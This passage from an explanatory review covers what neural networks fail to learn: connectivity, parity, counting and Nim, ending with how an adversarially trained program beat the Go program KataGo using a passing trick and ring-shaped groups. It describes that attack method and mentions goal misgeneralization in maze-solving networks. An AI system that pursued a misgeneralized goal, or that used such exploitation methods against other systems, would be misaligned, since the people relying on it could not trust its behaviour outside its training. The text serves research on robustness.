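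In 14 training runs of an eight-layer model for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not reliably need less training. When models wrote out the search step by step, three or four layers were enough to learn the task, but learning still got harder with larger graphs. A transformer can in principle solve connectivity if it writes enough steps, but these models did not easily learn to do so. All of them were small, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models, looped models or a gradual increase in difficulty during training might help.

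### Grids and separate chains

The shape of the graph also seems to matter. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers on one fixed graph at a time. The training data consisted of pairs of nodes, each labelled by whether a path leads from the first to the second. The network never received the graph itself as input and had to infer the labels for pairs left out of training. A language model faces a similar task when it has to combine many separate facts from its training data.

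On two-dimensional grids, where all edges point right or up, test accuracy was close to 100%. On ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60% with 50 nodes in total and 80% with 100 nodes. At most a third of the test pairs were connected, so a model that always predicted "not connected" would have scored higher than 60%. Larger models did better on grids but not on chains.

Roy and Saparov explain the difference by a shortcut that gives exact answers on grids. Each node of a grid has coordinates, and a path leads from u to v exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the same coordinate of u. A network that learns the coordinates can answer every question without tracing a path. Separate chains have no equally simple set of coordinates, because a node's position along its chain gives no information about nodes on other chains.

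However, the amount of data may matter as much as the shape. A ten-by-ten grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. When Roy and Saparov doubled the length of the ten chains, giving 1,900 connected pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. It was also close to 100% for five chains of 20 nodes, which have 950 connected pairs. The results on short chains therefore don't show that transformers cannot learn this kind of graph.

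### Paths and closed curves in images

Researchers had found similar problems in image networks some years earlier. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task called Pathfinder. Each image contains two long dashed paths, several shorter ones and two white circles. The network has to determine whether the circles are at the two ends of one path or on different paths. Counting the long paths or circles doesn't help, because every image has two of each.

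Longer paths were harder. After training on 900,000 images, convolutional networks with a single main layer did no better than chance on paths of 9 or 14 dashes. Most three-layer networks could handle 9 dashes, but among the five-layer networks only those with the largest windows came close to solving 14. A recurrent layer, which applies the same weights repeatedly, was nearly perfect on paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. It needed at least four repetitions for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14, as expected if it followed the path outwards.

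Some networks without recurrence also solved the task, including a 152-layer convolutional network with nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the recurrent one, and several networks designed to label every pixel. Pathfinder later became a test for transformers. *Long Range Arena* (2020) presents each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes a harder version, Path-X, with sequences of about 16,000 pixels.

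Rings raise the related problem of telling the inside of a closed curve from the outside. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, began by proving that common network designs can solve it with modest numbers of weights. One method draws a straight line from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means the pixel is inside. Another method starts at the edge of the image and repeatedly marks neighbouring pixels as outside, stopping at the curve. A recurrent network can do this with a single three-by-three window, whatever the size of the image.

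Networks trained on 95,000 images of one family of curves labelled nearly every new image of that family correctly but failed on other families. For example, networks trained on star-like shapes failed on spirals. Training on two families did not reliably help with a third. The intermediate states of one recurrent network partly explain these failures. The network spread the "outside" label inwards from the edge of the image, but also in both directions from the curve, so it had not learned to stop at the curve.

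Two designs that can solve the problem in theory didn't learn even their training images. That is also a failure of learnability, but it happened because training did not find good weights, not because of heuristics.

Recurrent networks did better when trained on smaller images. Villalobos and colleagues trained them on irregular curves in images of about 14 or 18 pixels a side and tested them at 42 pixels. The networks labelled at least 80% of images in every family without error, compared with less than 40% in two of the three families after training on large images. In the intermediate states, the label spread from the edge and stopped at the curve. Small images need fewer repetitions, which makes recurrent networks easier to train. Ye and colleagues also got a more general method by leaving out the longest examples, but in their case this helped because those examples rewarded a shortcut.

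Every image in this study contained exactly one closed curve, so the networks never had to determine whether a curve was closed. A Go program has to do this when a single missing stone can keep a group from forming a ring.

### Mazes without loops, and with them

Recurrent networks have produced some of the best results on connectivity, and also some of the clearest examples of methods that work only on the training distribution. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent convolutional network to mark the route through 9-by-9-pixel mazes. At test time they let it repeat its layers many more times than in training. It solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes. It also solved an 801-by-801 maze after 20,000 repetitions, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. Ordinary convolutional networks solved none of the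 59-by-59 mazes.

Two changes to earlier designs made this possible. The network received the original maze again at every repetition, so the problem was always available to it. Training also started from partly finished solutions at random stages, which discouraged the network from learning methods that depend on the number of repetitions so far.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the network had learned a general way to find paths. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route, and the start was always at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed both conditions in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Accuracy dropped rapidly once they removed some walls to create loops, and more repetitions did not help.

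The network's errors resembled those of a simple method for solving mazes without loops, which fills in every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, and so on until only the route is left. Like the marking procedure that message passing uses to detect cycles, this method never removes a loop. Knutson and colleagues compared the network's output with the method's on 143,000 mazes, and the two matched 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. The network had learned something very close to this method, which is correct only if the maze has no loops.

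Even that description is not quite right, because accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start was no longer a dead end, although filling dead ends still works on such mazes. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures, meaning that the network still competently follows a procedure that fitted the training mazes rather than the intended one of finding the shortest path.

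Removing each wall with a probability of just 1% puts a loop in about 15% of the training mazes, and retraining the networks on these mazes sharply improved their overall accuracy. But as Knutson and colleagues added more loops to the training data, the networks became worse at mazes larger than those they had trained on. Their errors also no longer matched any procedure the researchers could identify.

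More recent networks make far fewer mistakes on hard mazes. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports six runs on 1,000 test mazes each, with 36 failures in total, or 0.6%. Three were timeouts. Of the 33 wrong answers, 31 were unbroken routes to the goal that were longer than necessary, usually by two steps. Only one failed to reach the goal. The network therefore almost always found a connected path, and most of its errors were in finding the shortest one, which also depends on the whole maze. These results are for the kind of maze that the network was built to solve, so they don't show how it would handle a change in the mazes, which is the question Knutson and colleagues raised.

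### From small models to large ones

The main advantage of small models is that researchers control everything about the training data. Ye and colleagues could change the data while keeping the network the same to identify the cause of the failure. Nobody can easily do this with a system that has trained for weeks on games it generated itself. The experiments also show that a network can be nearly perfect on a billion-graph training distribution and still fail almost every example of a simpler kind. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that a large system computes connectivity.

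These results don't establish how often large systems fail in this way. The capacity of 3ᴸ applies to a simplified transformer that only solves connectivity, whereas KataGo's network is convolutional and learns about connection only as far as this helps it predict moves and results. Failures of small models can also disappear with scale, as they did when the 152-layer network solved Pathfinder. But this can't be counted on, because larger models did not learn the task more reliably in the experiments on search.

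The repairs may be harder to transfer to other concepts than the failures. Ye and colleagues had to know the diameter of every training graph to leave out those beyond the model's capacity, and a program that can compute diameter can already solve connectivity. Filtering the training data is also possible for rings of stones, which ordinary code can detect, but not for a concept that nobody can define precisely enough to sort the data by it.

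Experiments on small models also can't show which heuristic a particular large network has learned. A network that counts neighbours and one that fills in dead ends both score almost perfectly on their training distributions, but they fail on different inputs and for different reasons. One hypothesis is that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring, which would be another example of a local rule that works until the stones form a cycle. Testing this requires experiments on KataGo itself.

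## Counting, parity and cyclic arithmetic

Counting is a global structural concept, but how much a single stone, pixel or letter matters depends on the question. In a row of 101 random bits, a given bit affects whether most of them are 1s only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Changing any bit always changes the parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which makes parity the hardest simple question about a count.

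Parity also rules out the kind of shortcut that networks learned for connectivity. Counting neighbours gives the right answer for most pairs of nodes in a random graph. But reading 100 of 101 random bits gives no information about their parity, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that hasn't learned parity therefore scores about 50% on random bits, which makes the failure obvious. The failure can be much harder to notice in games, where positions are far from random.

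### How attention dilutes a single bit

An attention layer computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. Suppose every position gets the same weight. If 5 of 10 bits are 1s, the average is 0.5, and changing a 0 to a 1 raises it to 0.6. If 500 of 1,000 bits are 1s, the same change raises the average only from 0.500 to 0.501.

The layer can focus on one position by giving it a higher score, but the effect of a fixed score advantage also shrinks as the input grows. Weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so among n positions, one that scores 3 higher than all the others gets a weight of e³/(e³ + n − 1).

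| Positions | Weight with equal scores | Weight with a score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that stacking layers doesn't remove this effect. With any fixed number of layers, changing one symbol of the input changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The constant depends on the weights, and the proof assumes that none of the network's functions is arbitrarily steep. Flipping any bit of a string changes whether its number of 1s is odd or even, but the network must give almost the same output for both versions of a long string, so its predictions approach chance as strings get longer.

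This limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. A network that outputs 0.5001 for every odd string and 0.4999 for every even one still classifies every string correctly.

Hahn's result is stronger for hard attention, where each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn sets a small fraction of the bits to values that attract as much attention as possible and leaves the rest free. Each head in the first layer then depends on only a few free bits, so Hahn can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the argument for the next. After the last layer, the output depends on only a constant number of free bits, however long the input is. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network must be wrong on one of the two strings.

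### A hand-built transformer for parity

Ordinary attention can compute parity exactly. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) chose by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer that does this for strings of any length. Let k be the number of 1s and n the number of positions, including a start marker at position 0.

1. The first attention layer averages the bits, which gives every position the value k/n.
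2. Each position i also has the label i/n. From these values, the next part of the network computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), divided by n. The expression is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise, so it marks position k and no other.
3. Each position has a second label, +1 if its number is even and −1 if it is odd. The second attention layer has one head that favours odd positions and one that favours even positions. The sign of the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd.

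For example, if a string contains three 1s, the mark is at position 3, which is labeled "odd". The network represents the count as a position and reads the answer from that position's label.

This network made no errors when Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its final signal is only 2 tanh(c)/n² for strings of even length n, where c is a constant in the weights. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5000004. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can bring this probability close to 1 at any length. Hahn's bound doesn't cover the version with layer normalization because the rescaling can be arbitrarily steep.

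So transformers can express parity, but Chiang and Cholak found, as others had before them, that transformers do not learn it when trained on it. The researchers had more success with a task that depends only on the first symbol of a string. There, multiplying the attention scores by log n offset the dilution in the table above and helped networks handle longer strings than those in training. Parity has no single position for attention to focus on.

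### Why training misses the solution

The hand-built network's weights are hard to find by training because small errors can change its answer. At a length of 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the first average shifts the mark by one position and reverses the answer, and slightly unequal attention is enough to cause that error. Good weights therefore occupy a tiny region, called a sharp minimum, around which the training error rises steeply. Training starts from random weights and moves in steps of limited precision, so it is unlikely to reach this region or stay there.

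*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a transformer's output is sensitive to many positions of a long input, small changes to its weights destroy the function. Training therefore favours functions that depend less on individual symbols. This limit on learnability gets worse with length, but parity is learnable for short strings of a fixed length. Chiang and Cholak note that Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to compute it in 1986.

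Many questions about counts are easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, 2025) proved that transformers can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities between counts. An example is whether the square of the number of black stones exceeds the number of white stones times the number of empty points. Parity is not such a condition, because a polynomial in the number of 1s can change sign only as many times as its degree, while the parity changes with every additional 1. Minsky and Papert's proof about perceptrons used the same fact. Chiang and Cholak's network avoids this obstacle because its position labels alternate between odd and even.

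Keeping separate counts of many kinds of symbol causes a different problem. A transformer represents each kind of symbol by a vector with d entries. If there are at most d kinds, their vectors can all be at right angles to each other, and the sum of the vectors in a text records each count separately. With more than d kinds, some of the directions must overlap. For example, three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so a text with two copies of each symbol has the same sum as a text with five copies of each.

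A network could instead attend to copies of one symbol at a time. But *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai et al., 2024) proved that once the symbols outnumber the dimensions, the necessary weights become so large that exact counting is practically unlearnable for big vocabularies. In the paper's experiments, performance changed sharply around the point where the two numbers are equal. Models with up to 4 billion parameters also failed to count under conditions outside their training. The paper did not test the largest models.

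### Nim

The winning strategy in Nim depends entirely on parities. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position. Go is not impartial, because each player can place only stones of one colour.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum, or exclusive-or, has a 1 in every column where that count is odd. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

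| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The winning player always leaves a nim-sum of zero. Here, three columns are odd. Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the 8s column, so the winning move has to change that heap. Flipping its digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the only winning move takes 7 counters from the heap of 9. The opponent's next move changes one heap and makes at least one column odd, and the winning player can then make all the columns even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so this player takes the last counter.

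Because every heap can affect every column, a player who ignores one heap may be unable to tell who is winning. Suppose there is one heap of 2 and any number of heaps of 1. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of other heaps is even, and one counter if it is odd. Choosing between these moves is the parity problem.

### Self-play as heaps are added

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also added one of 13. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one element at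 a time. An LSTM can in principle compute parity by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it at every 1.

| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the value network identified the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than chance |

The policy got worse in the same way. With five heaps it chose winning moves much more often than a random player, but with seven there was almost no difference. The seven-heap agent improved against its earlier versions only for about the first 420 rounds of training.

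Even the five-heap agent had large blind spots. In the position worked out above, its policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9, which loses. The search did not correct this mistake even after more than four million visits. According to the reported percentages, only about nine of those visits went to the winning move, because the search rarely tries moves to which the policy gives a very low probability.

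The agent had probably seen few positions like this one. The winning first move removes the entire heap of 9, and the trained policy gave that move a probability of 97.9%, so positions that still contain the heap would have become rare in its own games. Zhou and Riis call an agent that wins from the starting position a champion, and one that finds the best move in every position an expert. Self-play mostly rewards becoming a champion, which is another version of the gap between average and worst-case performance.

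In other positions, search did make up for a bad policy. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the four moves that the six-heap agent's policy rated highest all lost, but after 65,536 visits the search rated the winning move highest. Zhou and Riis also set up a chess position equivalent to a small game of Nim. The policy of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, rated a losing move highest, but search corrected this after examining a few positions.

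With seven heaps, the policy rated all opening moves about equally and the value network gave every resulting position a value near zero, so the search had very little to guide it. After more than four million visits, two winning moves, taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, had each received about 1% of the search. The third winning move is taking 3 from the heap of 9. Zhou and Riis mistakenly list it as taking 7, and they give no figure for taking 3.

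They argue that parity breaks the feedback loop of self-play. In early games, weak play often causes winning positions to be labelled as lost. A network can still learn from such labels in Go, where parts of the board usually carry some information about the result, but in Nim parts of the position often carry none. Zhou and Riis had found in earlier experiments that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network that is learning parity no better than guessing. If the value network is guessing, the policy learns nothing useful from the search.

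Two control experiments offer some support. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that stores a separate entry for every position, the policy became about twice as accurate. The training method can therefore work, at least when it visits most positions. However, the table was not clearly better than the network at identifying the winner.

The other control was a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps. The same network learned this game within ten rounds of training. But the best move is always to take one counter from any of one's own heaps, so a network can play perfectly without comparing heap sizes. This version therefore removes other difficulties besides parity.

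The agents were also very small compared with KataGo. Their recurrent layer had 128 units, and they used between 50 and 100 visits per move. The results are good evidence that self-play can fail to learn a simple exact rule, but they don't show how a much larger network or a longer training run would do.

### What helps: an earlier board or better labels

A follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), proved that one restricted class of networks cannot play Nim perfectly with arbitrarily many heaps. These networks have a fixed depth, and a limited number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on, however many inputs it has. They can compute only problems in AC0, which doesn't include parity. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, whose thresholds can grow with the number of inputs.

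A player can often avoid computing the full nim-sum by looking at the previous board. Although the nim-sum is defined over all the heaps, if it was zero before the opponent moved, the new nim-sum is just the exclusive-or of the changed heap's old and new sizes. If the opponent reduces a heap from 5 to 4, for example, the new nim-sum is 1, so the reply has to change the last binary digit of some heap from 1 to 0.

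Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million examples labelled with all the winning moves. A network that received only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time, close to the 1 in 15 expected from guessing among the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums. A network that also received the previous board reached 54% after 23 passes through the data and 99.998% after 178. After 23 passes, nearly all its wrong moves were wrong only in the last binary digit, so it had learned three of the four digits long before the fourth.

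This is one training run with perfect labels, and the previous board always had a nim-sum of zero. Self-play provides neither advantage. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu added earlier boards to self-play in Chomp, an impartial game in which each move removes a square of a rectangular grid and everything above and to the right of it. The player who takes the bottom-left corner square loses. Play was still imperfect with the extra boards.

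Better labels helped much more. When Kong and colleagues also trained the policy on the best moves from an exact solver, the agent played complete games without a mistake on a 10-by-11 board and came close to doing so on a 9-by-10 board. Plain self-play therefore failed at least partly because of its training signal.

Kong and colleagues also found that plain self-play did not produce perfect play in Connect Four, which isn't an impartial game. Parity may make exact play harder to learn, but it isn't the only reason strong agents don't play perfectly.

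### Numbers on a circle

Networks learn periodic rules much more reliably when there are few inputs and the training data cover many of the possible cases. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers return to zero on reaching a fixed limit p. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 − 12 = 2. Parity is the same operation with p = 2, applied to a whole row of bits.

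In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly. By then it represented each number a as a point on each of several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πf/113 and f is a whole number that differs for each circle.

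Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. The network combined the coordinates using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113. With f = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so errors would be easy. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by showing that the network failed when they removed the frequencies it used but still worked well when they removed the others.

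This network learned a cyclic structure that works for pairs it had never seen. But it only had to combine two numbers, each with its own learned vector, so it did not have to keep a count over a long input. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, point out that researchers have disagreed about which algorithm similar networks use for more complicated groups.

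### How a language model tracks line length

Counting over many positions can also emerge from ordinary training. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word will fit. This isn't trivial, because its input consists of tokens, chunks of text of varying length, rather than individual characters.

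The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. The curve bends so that nearby counts stay distinguishable without a separate dimension for each. Several attention heads together add up the token lengths. Others compare the current count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that how closely the two match depends on how much room is left on the line. Altering these internal values changed the predicted line breaks, which shows that the model uses the count rather than just storing it.

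This kind of counting is easier than parity because lines have a limited length, a small error usually matters only near the end of a line, and wrapped text provides a huge number of examples. The researchers could still disrupt the mechanism by inserting certain character sequences that drew the attention of the counting heads.

### Coxeter groups

Grigsby and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that combines cyclic rules with longer sequences. The task uses a Coxeter group, a set of symmetries generated by reflections. This group consists of the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles, all of which can be built from three reflections, a, b and c. Words such as "abac" describe sequences of reflections. Applying the same reflection twice has no effect, and neither does applying "ab" three times, so many words describe the same symmetry. In one version of the task,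 the network had to determine which letters can begin a shortest word for a given symmetry.

The results depended heavily on the training words. Accuracy began to fall at a length of five for random words of ten letters, and at eight for words without immediate repetitions. It stayed close to 100% up to 36 letters when every word was in a standard form, meaning the alphabetically first of the shortest words for its symmetry.

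That last result does not require a global concept. Grigsby and colleagues proved that the first six letters of a word in standard form determine the answer. They found this theorem by noticing that the trained network's attention concentrated on the beginning of the word. The network's accuracy stayed high even when they hid everything after the fifth letter.

Finding the possible last letters requires information from the whole word. The answer depends on whether any letter at a position with the same parity as the word's length occurs again two places later. The network's attention showed the same alternating pattern. Position labels can provide each position's parity, as in Chiang and Cholak's network, so the pattern isn't evidence that the network counts.

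Grigsby and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to the quality and consistency of the data, but the datasets also differed in how many of the possible words they covered. Training used only 800 of the 59,049 possible ten-letter words. The standard-form data contained all 1,998 words of up to 36 letters, and 98% of the beginnings of test words had appeared in training. In a stricter test, Grigsby and colleagues trained the network on all 63 standard-form words of up to six letters and 136 longer ones, and it was right on all 7,335 beginnings it had not seen. The 63 short words contain every case of the six-letter rule. No set of short examples can cover every case for random words, because cancellations in the middle can bring distant letters together and change the answer.

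## How superhuman Go programs were beaten with ring-shaped groups

The small Nim agents missed winning moves in positions they rarely reached in their own games. A much stronger Go program could have the same problem, but the positions would be hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups before they did. They found the weakness by training another program solely to beat KataGo.

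### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

The researchers froze KataGo's weights, so it could not learn from its losses. Their own program, the attacker, could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker learned much as KataGo had, but from games against the frozen KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

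The attacker's search also had to change, because in self-play one network can predict the moves of both sides. The attacker used its own network for its own turns, but for KataGo's turns it drew a move at random from the probabilities in KataGo's policy. It therefore explored the replies KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones, whereas an ordinary search would look for the best reply. This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. The researchers also built a version that ran KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used it only in a few tests.

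The attacker began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers first matched it against weak networks from early in KataGo's training. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger network. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers let KataGo search as well, starting with 2 visits per move and ending with 131,072. They also raised the required win rate to 75%.

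### The passing trick

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker secured one corner, placed a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

Two human players would agree at this point that the stray stones were lost, remove them and give KataGo the win. These matches were scored automatically instead. Under the rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so the stray stones made most of KataGo's area worthless. Gleave and colleagues report that some Go players did not accept this as a real weakness, because the attack works only under computer rules. But KataGo had trained under those rules, and its input includes the rules in use.

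In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo went on to lose by about 86. The attacker's network, which is much smaller but has the same basic design, predicted the score with a typical error of about 2 points. A network of this kind can therefore evaluate such positions after training on them, which means KataGo's mistake here came from what it had learned rather than from a limit on what its network could represent.

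The researchers blocked the trick by adding a fixed rule to KataGo's code: the program could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as before in ordinary games, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. The researchers then repeated the whole training process against the patched program. The new attacker won by capturing ring-shaped groups, never by the passing trick.

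A patch like this can create new weaknesses. Sometimes whichever player moves first in part of the board will lose stones there, and a program that isn't allowed to pass may have to make that move. Another attacker learned to exploit this, but it lost to unpatched KataGo. The cyclic attack works just as well without the patch, so it doesn't depend on this weakness.

### How the attack unfolds

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the program's games. In one game, Pelrine played White without computer help against KataGo at 100,000 visits. By move 36, White had a small group near the top right that served as bait, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, so completing the ring was not in itself a mistake. By move 122, White's stones surrounded the ring from the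 outside. KataGo could still have defended the ring but did not do so in time. By move 210, none of its stones in the top right could escape capture, and it resigned.

White also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Apart from that, the plan had only three steps: offer a group for KataGo to surround, surround the ring KataGo forms, and make the capture certain before KataGo defends.

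The attacking program's games are similar, although its other moves are much worse. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. In a typical game, this estimate is above 99% most of the time and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before. In some games it swings back and forth first. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change more gradually.

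### Win rates

The final attacker used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| no search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are imprecise. With 50 games, a 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 84%, which includes the result at a million visits.

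Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. An earlier version that took 7.6% already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The attacker needed only about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but the later games each took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so much.

The attacker usually wins or loses by a huge margin. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The attacker won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

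The attacker beats superhuman Go programs but plays poorly against people. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In these games it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have held it back. But Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack did not work well even against an early, weak version of KataGo.

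Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, the attacker built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points. This fits the idea that KataGo recognizes small rings correctly but misjudges large ones. However, smaller boards may not have enough room for the bait, the ring and the stones that surround it.

### How much search helps

More search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo rated a winning move highest in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

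These positions came from an older attacker, which had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against much more search and set deeper traps. In 25 of the older attacker's wins, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the final attacker's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each with a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move every time.

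Eight moves is not very far ahead for a program that examines millions of positions, so depth alone probably doesn't explain these failures. The network's errors probably misdirect the search, as they did in Nim. If the network doesn't detect the danger to the ring, it rates a defensive move as a wasted turn, and the search may hardly examine what happens if the program doesn't defend.

The win rates may understate how often KataGo misjudges rings. In 50 games at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, but in five of those it had trapped the ring and was winning before it made a mistake that let the ring escape. When the researchers replayed these five positions and let the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all of them, although one took 100,000 simulated visits for each of KataGo's turns.

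Unlimited search would in theory remove the weakness, but even ten million visits per move take more than an hour on powerful consumer hardware.

### Other programs and other players

Wang and colleagues also ran the attacker, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games against programs this strong.

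The low rates do not mean that these programs judge rings much better than KataGo does, because the attacker searched as if its opponent were KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong. David Wu, KataGo's creator, entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program based on AlphaZero's method. He reported in a discussion of the attack that all three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo did. Wu suggests that the results differ mainly because the attacker had trained specifically against KataGo, though programs may also differ in how readily they build the shapes that the attack needs.

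People can adapt the attack to new opponents. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest bot at the time, a KataGo bot that the team had not helped set up. Pelrine then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won every time. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

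These wins are better evidence of a shared weakness than the automatic transfer. A person learned a general plan from the attacking program's games and used it against programs with different weights. They could not have done this if the attack depended on exact move sequences that happened to confuse one set of weights.

However, all these programs combine convolutional networks with AlphaZero-style training, so the wins do not show how much of the weakness comes from the network's design and how much from self-play. Members of the team raised this question, and Wu said at the time that a transformer might do better or worse. The experiments also do not explain what the networks compute when they misjudge a ring.

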